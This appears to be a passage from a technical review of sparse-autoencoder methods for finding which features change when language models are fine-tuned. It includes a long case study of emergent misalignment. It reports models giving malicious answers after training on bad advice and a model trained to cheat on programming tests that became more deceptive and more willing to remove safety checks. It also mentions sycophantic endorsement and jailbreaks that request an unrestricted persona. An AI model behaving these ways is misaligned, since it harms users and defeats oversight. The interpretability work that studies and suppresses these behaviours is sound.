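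For example, suppose $(1,0)$ stands for French and $(0,1)$ for legal language. A dictionary with both directions turned by 45 degrees reconstructs every activation equally well, but French text now gives strengths of 0.71 and −0.71 on two features instead of 1 on a single feature. An SAE's sparsity constraint favours some directions over others, which limits how freely they can rotate. Still, a dictionary can reconstruct activations well even when its features have lost their meaning, and the Pythia result suggests that this can happen in practice.

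### Do different features fire?

Galichin and colleagues propose that dictionaries transfer because of "feature drift", meaning that fine-tuning changes when existing features fire rather than creating new ones. A simpler explanation is that the two models' activations are nearly identical, so any SAE that works on one will work on the other. To test this, they ran both models on the same 10 million tokens and kept only those where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. This left 13% to 17% of the tokens, depending on depth.

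They computed two measures on these tokens. Write $x$ for the starting model's activation, $x'$ for the fine-tuned model's, $\hat{x}'$ for the SAE's reconstruction of $x'$, and $F$ and $F'$ for the sets of features that fire in each model. The Explained Ratio and the Intersection Ratio are

$$\text{ER} = \frac{\text{MSE}(x',\hat{x}')}{\text{MSE}(x',x)}, \qquad \text{IR} = \frac{|F \cap F'|}{|F \cup F'|},$$

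where MSE is the mean squared error. An ER below 1 means that the reconstruction is closer to the fine-tuned model's activation than the starting model's activation is. It ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The IR ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. If all 100 places are full on each token, an IR of 0.5 means that about 67 features fire in both models, and an IR of 0.1 means that only about 18 do.

The ER result is weaker than it looks because the selected tokens make a low value easy to get. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity $c$ have a squared distance of $2(1-c)$, which is at least 0.2 on every selected token. An SAE with a squared error of 0.1 would have an ER of 0.5 or lower on all these tokens. On a token where the cosine is 0.99, the squared distance is 0.02 and the same SAE would have an ER of 5. The result does show that the SAE can follow the fine-tuned model where the two models differ a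 lot, but they differ less on most tokens.

The IR has a different problem. It counts a feature as lost whether its strength fell from 10 to 0 or it just dropped out of the top 100. Any measure that depends on which features are on has this weakness.

### How thresholds exaggerate small changes

Thresholds may also account for part of the drop in feature similarity that Chopra found on Gemma 3 1B. At layer 22, the final cosine similarities for his four tasks were:

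| Fine-tuning task | Raw activations | Features (262k SAE) |
|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.976 | 0.873 |

A few features crossing their thresholds can produce a gap this large. Suppose every feature has a threshold of 1.0. On one token, the encoder scores 20 features at 1.02, so they fire, and nine others at 0.98, so they stay at zero. Fine-tuning lowers nine of the active features to 0.98 and raises the nine inactive ones to 1.02. The cosine similarity between the two sets of 29 scores is 0.9995. After thresholding, the two models share 11 of their 20 active features, and the cosine similarity falls to 0.55.

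Real SAEs do have many features this close to the edge. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) tested five pairs of public TopK SAEs on small Pythia models by setting one feature to zero and observing the SAE at the next layer. This changed which features fired in 74–89% of cases. When it did, the features that switched on or off accounted for an average of 73–84% of the squared change in feature strengths. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, whose feature strengths rise smoothly from zero, features that crossed zero accounted for only 5%. Li also found that translating the switching features back into an activation gave a larger change than had occurred in the model itself.

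Rewording a sentence has a similar effect. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared TopK features on GPT-2 before and after paraphrasing the input. Among the active features closest to the cutoff, 94.1% stopped firing, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. In Qwen and Gemma models, features closer to the cutoff were also more likely to switch. If a paraphrase can remove a feature from the list, then a feature's disappearance after fine-tuning is weak evidence that the model has lost the concept.

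Chopra does not compare fine-tuning with a random change of equal size, so we can't tell how much of the drop to 0.557 comes from thresholds. He does push the starting model's activations and count which features switch, but only along the main directions in which fine-tuning moved them. He also doesn't report the FVU on the fine-tuned models.

The table gives some reason to think that thresholds don't fully explain the changes in features. Training on tool calling moved the raw activations slightly more than training on refusals did, yet it changed the features much less, so the size of the movement can't be the only factor. But each task used its own test text, with only 13 examples for tool calling, and some texts may put more features near their thresholds.

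Chopra also concludes that safety training acts mainly on early layers, but this conclusion has a more basic problem. He reports 30 switched features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22 for the refusal task, and no such excess at layer 7 for the other tasks. The method selects directions that switch unusually many features and lists the top ten features for each, so the totals are just ten times the number of selected directions. Three directions passed the cutoff at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The feature similarity for the same training run was 0.898 at layer 7 and 0.707 at layer 22, which suggests that training changed layer 22 more.

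Comparing the encoder scores before the threshold is applied would help show how much of a drop comes from features switching on or off. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) tracked the distance between the original and fine-tuned models' SAE features during fine-tuning of Gemma 3 1B, along with the angles between the subspaces that the models' activations occupy. The angles don't depend on a threshold, and the paper reports that they reflect the drift in the SAE features. This makes it less likely that thresholds produce all of the drift, but it doesn't show how much of any particular drop they explain.

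### The refusal study

Refusal is a good test of feature drift because chat models learn during fine-tuning to refuse harmful requests, and earlier work found that a single direction largely controls this behaviour. Galichin and colleagues computed that direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They took layer 15 activations at the last token before the response and subtracted the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones.

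Next, they looked for features of the base model's SAE that fire more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, first using the base model's activations and then the chat model's. They kept the top 64 features each time, and only 5 appeared in both lists. They then combined the directions in each list, with non-negative weights, to match the refusal direction as closely as possible. The combination from the chat model's list reached a cosine similarity of 0.51, and the one from the base model's list reached 0.34.

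In causal tests, the combination from the chat model's list had strong effects. Removing it from the chat model's activations largely disabled refusals, about as well as removing the true direction did. Adding it made the model refuse many harmless requests. The combination from the base model's list had much weaker effects. So some of the features that respond to harmful requests in the chat model matter for refusal, and the SAE had learned all of these features before the model's chat training.

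A cosine similarity of 0.51 is low, however. The best combination of the 64 features accounts for about a quarter of the squared length of the refusal direction (0.51² ≈ 0.26). The rest may lie along existing features outside the list, or along a direction that the dictionary lacks. The fitting procedure also chose the weights using the true direction as its target. This helps explain why the combination worked as well as it did, and it means the experiment doesn't show whether someone could have found the refusal direction from the features alone. The base model's list is a useful partial control, because it went through the same procedure and did worse.

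The small overlap between the lists may also come from the difference in prompt format. The chat model received its prompts in the chat template, while the base model received a plain instruction followed by a newline. Some of the 59 features that differ may respond to the template. Giving both models the same format would show whether they do.

### Reusing features or creating new ones

The refusal study is part of a wider dispute over whether fine-tuning creates new features. Galichin and colleagues argue that it mostly uses existing features in new ways, and they cite work on "misaligned persona" features that exist before training on harmful examples and grow stronger during it. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) similarly found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on mathematical reasoning mainly shifted a small subset of existing SAE features. But Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) note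 in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that studies with crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for the base and fine-tuned models, have reported concepts with no direction in the base model.

A fixed dictionary can't settle whether fine-tuning creates new features or reuses old ones, because it either expresses a new direction as a mixture of old features or leaves it in the reconstruction error. A small rise in the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) limits how much variance the new directions can explain, but a rare direction can trigger an important behaviour while explaining hardly any variance. Showing that old features can express a change is also weak evidence of reuse if any number of them may be used, since tens of thousands of directions in a space with a few thousand dimensions can approximate almost any vector. The result is informative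 only when a few old features are enough to express the change.

The most informative case comes from reasoning models, which often stop partway through a problem, write "Wait" and try something else. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied this backtracking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B. They gave both models the same reasoning texts and computed a direction at layer 10 of each without an SAE, by subtracting the overall average activation from the average activation shortly before a backtrack. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

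Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model increased backtracking about as much as adding the reasoning model's own direction. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. The base model's direction did not simply raise the probability of words like "Wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract that the reasoning model has learned to use as a cue to backtrack.

Ward and colleagues studied only one reasoning model and call their result an "existence proof". The direction is present on a large share of tokens, and the model sometimes backtracks without it, so it can only be part of the mechanism. Random noise also made the model write "Wait" more often, but by much less than the direction did.

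Even so, the experiment suggests that both sides of the dispute can be right about the same behaviour, because the base model already represented the cue and fine-tuning taught the later layers to respond to it. Comparing features at a single layer can therefore miss one that the behaviour depends on. If both models compute the cue on the same text, its feature may hardly change at layer 10, so a ranking there would put it near the bottom.

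## Ranking the features that change and testing which ones matter

With a dictionary that fits both models, a researcher can rank the features by how much they changed, then intervene on the top ones to find out which affect the model's behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to versions of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned on bad advice. Later studies build on their procedure.

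The ranking starts from a set of texts $E$, which both models process. In each text $x$ the researcher picks a set of tokens $T_x$, averages the strength $f_i$ of feature $i$ over those tokens, and then averages over the texts. The feature shift $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the two models' averages:

$$\bar f_i = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{x \in E}\frac{1}{|T_x|}\sum_{t \in T_x} f_i(x,t), \qquad \Delta_i = \bar f_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{before}}.$$

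Averaging within each text first gives every text the same weight. Pooling all the tokens would let a few long texts dominate.

### Subtracting a control

Fine-tuning on medical advice will probably strengthen a model's medical features whether the advice is good or bad. To isolate the effect of the bad advice, a researcher can fine-tune a second copy of the starting model on harmless data from the same domain, with the same settings. Here is an invented example with the average strengths of four features:

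| Feature | Starting model | Fine-tuned model | Control model | Raw shift | Shift minus control's shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| B | 4.00 | 4.60 | 4.55 | +0.60 | +0.05 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.88 | +0.40 | +0.02 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.78 | −0.60 | −0.58 |

B has the largest raw rise, but it also rose by 0.55 in the control. After subtracting the control's change, A has the largest rise, although its raw rise was the smallest of the three. D fell by 0.60, and the control accounts for only 0.02 of that, so this is a real fall that a researcher who looks only at rises would miss.

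The last column is the fine-tuned model's average minus the control's, because the starting model's average cancels out. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compute this difference directly in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers, and trained controls on harmless answers from the same domains. Training on the harmful answers caused emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples behaves badly more broadly. Between 17% and 35% of these models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with at most 0.42% for the controls.

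The starting model's averages are still worth keeping. If a feature averages 0.50 in both the starting and the fine-tuned model but 0.30 in the control, subtracting the control's average from the fine-tuned model's gives +0.20, even though fine-tuning on the harmful data didn't change the feature's average.

Subtracting the changes found in a control model can also hide a change that matters. If training on harmless medical answers makes a model more flattering as well, the subtraction hides the flattery. The result still shows what the harmful answers added, but it is not enough to predict how the model will treat its users.

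### Which text and which tokens

Vetter and colleagues ran their models on 44 prompts chosen to bring out misaligned behaviour. Such prompts are suitable for finding the cause of a known problem, but finding unknown side effects requires broader text, because a change in a feature that fires only on tax questions won't show up if the prompts include none.

Comparing the models on their own answers would mix differences in the text with differences in how the models process it. Suppose a feature for list markup averages 0.2 when the starting model processes its own answers and 1.0 when the fine-tuned model processes its own. If the feature averages 0.9 when the starting model processes the fine-tuned model's answers, then 0.7 of the 0.8 rise comes from the text, which contains more lists, and only 0.1 comes from a difference in how the two models process it.

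The choice of tokens matters just as much. Vetter and colleagues left out the system prompt and averaged over all the remaining tokens. This can hide a change on a single token. For example, a rise of 5 on the last of 200 tokens raises the average by only 0.025. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) avoids this by using only the final token of each text, which for a prompt is where the model starts its answer.

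Measuring features only at the final token can miss many that matter. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tested features on factual recall, simple arithmetic and other short tasks in four models. In three of the models, about a third of the selected features affected the answer but looked irrelevant when measured only at the final token. Almost none of these features ever fire on that token. Computing the shift across all tokens as well as at the final one takes little extra compute.

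### Strength, firing rate and relative change

A feature can have an average strength of 0.10 by firing at strength 1 on 10% of the tokens or at strength 10 on 1% of them. Reporting how often each feature fires separates the two cases. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* similarly counts how often a feature is among the $K$ strongest on the final token. Counts miss features that were already on and grew stronger, and they exaggerate small changes that cross a threshold.

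Ranking by relative change would have put feature A first even without a control, because A rose fivefold while C rose 1.8-fold and B 1.15-fold. But a feature that goes from 0.0001 to 0.001 rises tenfold, perhaps because of one token. Dividing each shift by the feature's standard deviation across texts is usually safer, as long as the feature fires on enough texts.

Absolute shifts are comparable across features only if the features' decoder directions have equal lengths, so *MoRFI* (Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas, 2026) rescales every direction to length 1 and multiplies each feature's strength by its direction's original length.

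### Testing thousands of features at once

If fine-tuning had changed nothing, testing every feature in a dictionary of 262,000 at the usual 5% level would still produce about 13,000 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a feature needs a p-value below about 0.0000002. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged features. Dropping features that never fire on the chosen text also reduces the number of tests. Vetter and colleagues found that only 7–27% of features shifted at all in their experiments.

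These tests are unreliable if they treat tokens as independent, because tokens in the same text resemble each other. It is better to resample whole texts with replacement many times and see which features stay near the top of the ranking.

Dimakopoulos and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on seven mixtures of question-answering data each, with the share of facts unknown to the starting model ranging from 0% to 100%. More unknown facts made the models worse at answering questions in general. The researchers kept a feature only if its average activation rose or fell steadily across the mixtures and if it ranked among the 1,000 largest changes in every one of 1,000 resamples. This left between 160 and 713 rising features per model, and a similar number of falling ones. They applied no formal correction, and relied on the strict filter and later steering tests instead.

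Resampling texts does not measure variation between training runs. Repeating the fine-tuning with a different random seed might shift other features, and a single pair of models can't reveal this. The seven mixtures help because a chance shift in one model is unlikely to fit a steady trend across all of them. Vetter and colleagues used only one seed, but prioritized features that shifted in several of their three domains.

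### Why a shift is not a cause

Suppose two features always fire together at the same strength, and the later layers use only the second. If fine-tuning raises both, they shift by the same amount and predict the model's behaviour equally well, but changing only the first has no effect on that behaviour.

Guo and colleagues prove a more general version of this point. Activations from ordinary text show how a model's output varies along the directions in which those activations differ. If an intervention pushes an activation in a direction where they don't differ, the data are compatible with any effect, positive or negative. The proof concerns features within one model, but ranking features by how much they shift also relies on activations alone.

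In one of their examples, Gemma 2 9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature ranked first by association with correct answers barely changed this probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large. They picked this example after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

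Fine-tuned models show the same mismatch between a feature's rank and its effect. In Gemma 3 27B, Vetter and colleagues found a feature for prompts that try to turn the assistant into an "evil" persona. It ranked only 87th, 120th and 92nd by shift in the three domains, but adding its direction to a control model made 62% of answers misaligned, more than any of their fine-tuning runs did. A feature for sarcastic asides ranked between 24th and 32nd, but adding its direction made only 11% of answers misaligned. They found no correlation between rank and steering effect in any of the four models. However, most of the features they steered were among the 200 with the largest shifts, so this doesn't rule out that the top 200 tend to have stronger effects than the rest of the dictionary.

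Dimakopoulos and colleagues compared their steady-trend method with a plain ranking by the shift between the 0% and 100% models. The two lists shared only 18–41% of their features. Steering features that ranked high by shift but failed the trend test improved the 100% model's accuracy in 11% of the tests on Llama, 24% on Gemma and 33% on Mistral. These tests cover only the features on which the methods disagree, though, and seven of the twelve features that the researchers highlight as most effective were in both lists. Ranking by shift is therefore a weak guide, but it has some value.

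A feature can also matter without shifting much, as the backtracking experiments suggest.

### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation while the model runs:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\, d_i.$$

Researchers usually add a feature's direction to the starting model or a control to test whether the feature can produce the new behaviour by itself, and subtract it from the fine-tuned model to test whether the behaviour depends on it. The two tests can give different results. Vetter and colleagues found that subtracting the features that produced the most misalignment in Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B did not reliably suppress it in the misaligned versions.

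Raw values of the strength $\alpha$ are hard to compare between models. Vetter and colleagues needed values between 2 and 4 for Llama 3.1 8B and between 4,500 and 8,000 for Gemma 3 27B. Expressing the added vector's length as a fraction of the typical activation length makes the values comparable.

If the steering strength is too high, the text becomes incoherent. A judge may then mistake this for a change in behaviour, or miss a real change. Wang and colleagues, who steered 1,000 features out of 2.1 million, adjusted the strength for each so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent. Vetter and colleagues used the same limit, and counted an answer as misaligned only if the judge also found it reasonably coherent. Their 62% result came with 9.6% incoherent answers. Since the 10% limit is arbitrary, plotting the rates of misaligned and incoherent answers against steering strength is more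 informative than reporting a single best value.

Picking the best value also exaggerates the effect. If a researcher tries thirty features at six strengths each and reports the highest score, that score will be partly due to luck. Retesting the best combinations on new prompts corrects for this. When Dimakopoulos and colleagues did so, the average improvement in accuracy from their best features fell only from 23.0% to 21.2%.

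Even a steering result that holds up may not show what caused the loss of accuracy. In the same study, the best steering vectors were 1.9 to 4.1 times as long as the whole average difference between the 0% and 100% models' activations at that layer. The most effective feature in Llama had fallen as the share of unknown facts rose, yet pushing it down further raised accuracy from 17.8% to 23.8%. The intervention therefore does not undo the fine-tuning. It shows that the feature's direction can affect recall, but not that the feature's fall caused the loss.

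### Ablation

Ablating a feature usually means subtracting its contribution $f_i d_i$ from the activation and leaving the rest unchanged, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Replacing the whole activation with the SAE's output would add the reconstruction error to the effect being measured.

Setting a feature to zero tests everything it does, and not only what fine-tuning changed. In the invented table, zeroing B in the fine-tuned model removes 4.60 on average, of which fine-tuning contributed 0.60. Zeroing D removes the remaining 0.20 and takes the model even further from where it started. A closer test is to return the feature to its strength in the starting model on the same token:

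$$x' \leftarrow x' + (f_i - f'_i)\, d_i,$$

where $x'$ and $f'_i$ are the fine-tuned model's values. On average, this lowers A by 0.08 and raises D by 0.60.

Another common choice is to replace the feature's strength with its average over many texts. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) points out that zero and the average are both arbitrary amounts of removal. Suppose a neuron has value 6 on true statements and 2 on false ones. On a true statement, setting the neuron to the midpoint, 4, removes the information about truth, and setting it to 2 reverses that information. Setting it to 0 lowers it by another 2, so the result doesn't show what happens when the information is merely missing.

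Ablation can also understate how much a component does, because other components can compensate for its loss. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), ablating one attention layer caused another to contribute more. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that a few neurons often accounted for most of a layer's compensation, while many others changed slightly, in ways that largely cancelled out.

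Ahmad and colleagues argue that these components already counteract the signal before it is removed, rather than switching on in response to the damage. For example, suppose a feature adds 3 to an answer's score, and a later neuron subtracts 1 because the feature is present. Ablating the feature removes both contributions, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3, and the neuron seems to have "repaired" a third of the loss.

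To test this, they gradually reduced and reversed a signal that four models use to judge whether a statement is true. Of the 81 later neurons and similar units they measured, 68 responded roughly in proportion, with 52 opposing the signal and 16 passing it on. The researchers had chosen units whose output visibly promotes or suppresses words for "true" and "false", so the ratio may not hold elsewhere, and nobody knows yet whether SAE features behave the same way. Still, a small effect from an ablation is weak evidence that a feature does little.

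Feature splitting causes a similar problem when researchers test features one at a time, because removing one of twenty features for apologising may change almost nothing. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features with the highest statistical scores are not the best choice for steering. Features whose directions were similar to that of a linear classifier for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well, which suggests testing such features together. Ferrao and colleagues, for example, ablated style features as a group.

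### Latent attribution

Steering is slow because the model has to generate new text for every feature and strength. On shared data-centre GPUs, testing one feature at one strength took Vetter and colleagues 40 to 90 minutes on the smaller models and three to five hours on Gemma 3 27B. Testing two million features this way is impractical, so most studies steer only the features with the largest shifts and may miss the ones that matter.

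In December 2025, two OpenAI researchers described a way to choose better candidates. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, estimate how much each feature contributed to an answer that the model has already written. Let $L$ be the loss on that answer, meaning the negative log of the probability that the model assigns to it. Removing a feature that helped produce the answer should raise $L$. If $a_t$ is the activation at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar a$ the average activation over many prompts and $g_t$ the gradient of $L$ with respect to $a_t$, then the rise in loss from setting the activation's component along $d_i$ to its average value is approximately

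$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big).$$

The first factor measures how sensitive the loss is to the feature's direction, and the second measures how far the activation is from its average along that direction. For example, if the activation is 2 above average and the gradient is −0.2, the estimate is 0.4. A direction with a strong gradient but a near-average activation scores near zero, because it could have produced the answer but did not. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient needed to score every feature.

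To focus on the behaviour instead of the topic, Dupre la Tour and Mossing compare two answers to the same prompt, one with the behaviour and one without. They subtract the second answer's estimate from the first's, so estimates of 0.4 and 0.1 give a difference of 0.3. This tends to cancel whatever the two answers have in common. They average the difference over the prompt's tokens and over many pairs, then steer with the top features as a separate check.

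Their first experiment used 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers and a model they had fine-tuned on inaccurate health information. The second used 148 pairs and a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. In each case they took the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution. For comparison, they also took the 100 with the largest difference in average strength between the bad model and a separate well-behaved one.

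In both experiments, ranking by attribution found more features than ranking by shift that could steer the bad model towards good behaviour or the well-behaved model towards bad behaviour, and the average effect was larger. Ranking by shift had therefore missed some features that affected the behaviour. The same feature ranked first by attribution both times. It fires on heated political writing, and steering with it produced provocative, violent rhetoric. It raised misalignment by 53% and unwanted endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature in either list.

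The method needs only one model, so it can be used when the starting model is unavailable. But it can't show that fine-tuning changed anything, since a high-scoring feature may have had the same role in the starting model. Guo and colleagues define attribution for any specified edit, which suggests combining the two approaches by estimating the effect of returning each feature to its strength in the starting model. A feature would then score highly only if its strength had shifted and it influenced the answer.

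The approximation assumes that the gradient stays about the same while the feature changes, which can be badly wrong. Suppose the probability of an answer is $\sigma(z)$ and a feature alone raises $z$ from 0 to 6. At $z=6$ the probability is almost 1 and the gradient of the loss is only −0.0025, so the formula predicts that removing the feature would raise the loss by 0.015, but the true rise is 0.69. Averaging the gradient over several points between 0 and 6, a method called integrated gradients, largely fixes this but takes more computation.

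Guo and colleagues checked the approximation against real interventions. It matched very small steering steps almost perfectly. With steps as large as a feature's highest natural strength, it still predicted the direction of the effect correctly in nearly all cases. At five times that strength, it was off by more than half in most cases. When ablating a single feature had some effect, the approximation predicted the correct sign 91–97% of the time, compared with 17–35% for a linear prediction from activations alone. The comparison disadvantages the linear prediction, because it uses only the final token and often predicts no effect, which counts as wrong. The results still support using attribution to shortlist features, with steering at realistic strengths as the final test.

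### Misleading labels and random features

A feature's label is a poor guide to what steering with it will do. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives features from Gemma 2 models two scores. The first measures whether a feature fires on the words that its direction promotes, and the second measures whether steering with it makes the model write those words. Features that did well only on the first score were poor for steering, even when their labels looked relevant.

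Labels still help to narrow the search. Vetter and colleagues chose 126 features across their four models, mostly by reading machine-written descriptions, and 25 of them produced misalignment. To see how much of this any shifted feature would do, they also steered 50 random features per model from the same pool of large shifts. The table gives the average of each feature's best misalignment rate:

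| Model | Chosen features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

This is good evidence that steering does not cause misalignment indiscriminately. However, the comparison leaves out Gemma 3 27B, which gave the most striking result. The researchers also tried extra steering strengths on promising features, which may have given the chosen features a small advantage.

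Without random features for comparison, a reader can't tell an effect specific to the chosen features from a general disturbance to the model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing show the usual range for random features in their plots.

The results of steering tests also depend on which features are used for comparison. Dimakopoulos and colleagues used ten features per model whose strength hardly changed across the mixtures, and steering with them mostly lowered accuracy. Features chosen because they changed least may never fire on the questions, so their directions may be unrelated to the task and more likely to lower accuracy. Random features that fire on the same text and shifted by similar amounts make a fairer comparison, provided that the same number of steering strengths are tried for both groups.

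## A complete case: bad advice and broad misalignment

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and it did not appear after training on secure code or on insecure code presented as educational. The second result suggests that the apparent reason for writing the code matters as well as the code itself.

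This makes emergent misalignment a good case for comparing features. Knowing that a model was trained to write insecure code and then behaved maliciously doesn't explain how the training led to the behavior.

### Eight kinds of bad advice

Wang and colleagues first tested whether the effect was limited to code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. One question, for example, is about nosebleeds after using a sauna. The correct answer suggests a saline spray and a visit to a doctor. The obviously wrong answer recommends more time in the sauna, and the subtly wrong one recommends taking aspirin, which thins the blood, before using the sauna.

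The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on each dataset with three random seeds and asked the resulting models 44 questions unrelated to the training data, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. A grading model counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

Every dataset of wrong answers caused misalignment, and no dataset of correct answers did. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, a model asked for ten quick ways to make money listed robbing a bank first. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, which suggests that the fine-tuning does more than weaken learned refusals.

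### From 2.1 million features to ten

The SAE was a TopK dictionary of 2.1 million features, with 64 active per token. Wang and colleagues trained it on middle-layer activations from the GPT-4o base model, over 136 billion tokens of pretraining text, because they expected the relevant features to form during pretraining. They ranked the features by their average increase in activation on the 44 questions across nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code.

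Next, they steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features, at 0.4 times the typical length of an activation. They retested the 40 features that caused the most misalignment at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75, and for each one kept the highest strength within their 10% limit on incoherent answers. These ten features had the strongest effects:

| Feature | Rank by rise on the 44 questions | Rank by rise on the training data |
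|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcastic fictional characters | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic bad advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing reviews | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fan fiction | 274 | below 1,000 |
| The opposite of common sense | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | below 1,000 |

None of the nine features that rose most is on this list. If Wang and colleagues had steered only the top 20, they would have missed every feature on the list except the toxic persona feature.

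The last column comes from a second ranking, which used 100 examples from each training dataset instead of the 44 questions. This is closer to a real audit, where nobody knows yet which questions will reveal a problem. The toxic persona feature and the three sarcasm features, which had the strongest effects, still ranked in the top 100. But an auditor would have to recognise them from their descriptions, because the steering test needs a known behaviour to measure.

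The features also affect different kinds of misbehaviour. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with the sarcasm and satire feature could produce factual errors. Obviously wrong training data mainly made the sarcasm features more active, and subtly wrong data made the understatement feature more active.

### The toxic persona feature

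In web text, this feature activates most strongly on quotations from morally dubious characters. The examples in OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) include German airmen in the Second World War laughing about firing on a crowd and a fan-fiction character scheming to force a marriage. In chats, the feature responds to jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's restrictions.

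The feature responds most to jailbreaks that ask the model to play an unrestricted character. Wang and colleagues tested it on 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary ones. Its peak strength was higher on a jailbreak of this kind than on an ordinary prompt 96% of the time, and higher than on another kind of jailbreak 93% of the time. When they steered GPT-4o with the feature, the model answered like a comically evil character. The label has more support than most because it fits both the text that activates the feature and the feature's effect on the output.

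Among the models trained on synthetic advice and code, the rise in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Even one test question was enough to tell them apart accurately. But Wang and colleagues had chosen the feature using nine of the same misaligned models, so this isn't an independent test.

Results on other training data are less consistent. Some models fine-tuned on human-written text gave malicious answers even though the feature hardly rose. These models were often incoherent, and Wang and colleagues think a different effect explains their malicious answers. The feature rose in a copy of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests. That model scored 0% on the misalignment questions, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks.

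Adding the feature's direction to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, which increased with steering strength. Subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. The reduction was almost complete in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal advice, so the feature can't be the whole mechanism.

The closest counterpart in an open model is the "evil" persona feature that Vetter and colleagues found in Gemma 3 27B. Subtracting it at the best strength for each model lowered misalignment from 35.0% to 5.4% after training on harmful medical advice, and from 27.1% to 6.3% after harmful security advice. After harmful legal advice, the rate fell only from 25.4% to 16.3%.

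### Recovery after training on correct answers

Wang and colleagues also took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. Misalignment practically disappeared after about 120 examples. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well and left 0.5% of answers misaligned, even though the original training had nothing to do with health.

The repair was less complete than these scores suggest. On a broader set of tests, some behaviours had not returned to normal after 180 training steps. In the model retrained on health advice, the toxic persona feature's activation fell but stayed above its original level. This model was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. A model can therefore keep the narrow habit of writing insecure code after the broad misbehaviour has gone, and a developer who tested it only on the 44 questions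 would not notice.

### The features that fell

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* used the same SAE to study the 1,000 features whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. Seven of the ten features that best restored good behaviour when added back are about answering questions or giving advice.

The feature whose activation fell most, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" feature, was also the most effective at restoring good behaviour. Adding it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model. On web pages it fires on practical explanations, and in chats it is the most active feature on the token that marks the start of the assistant's reply.

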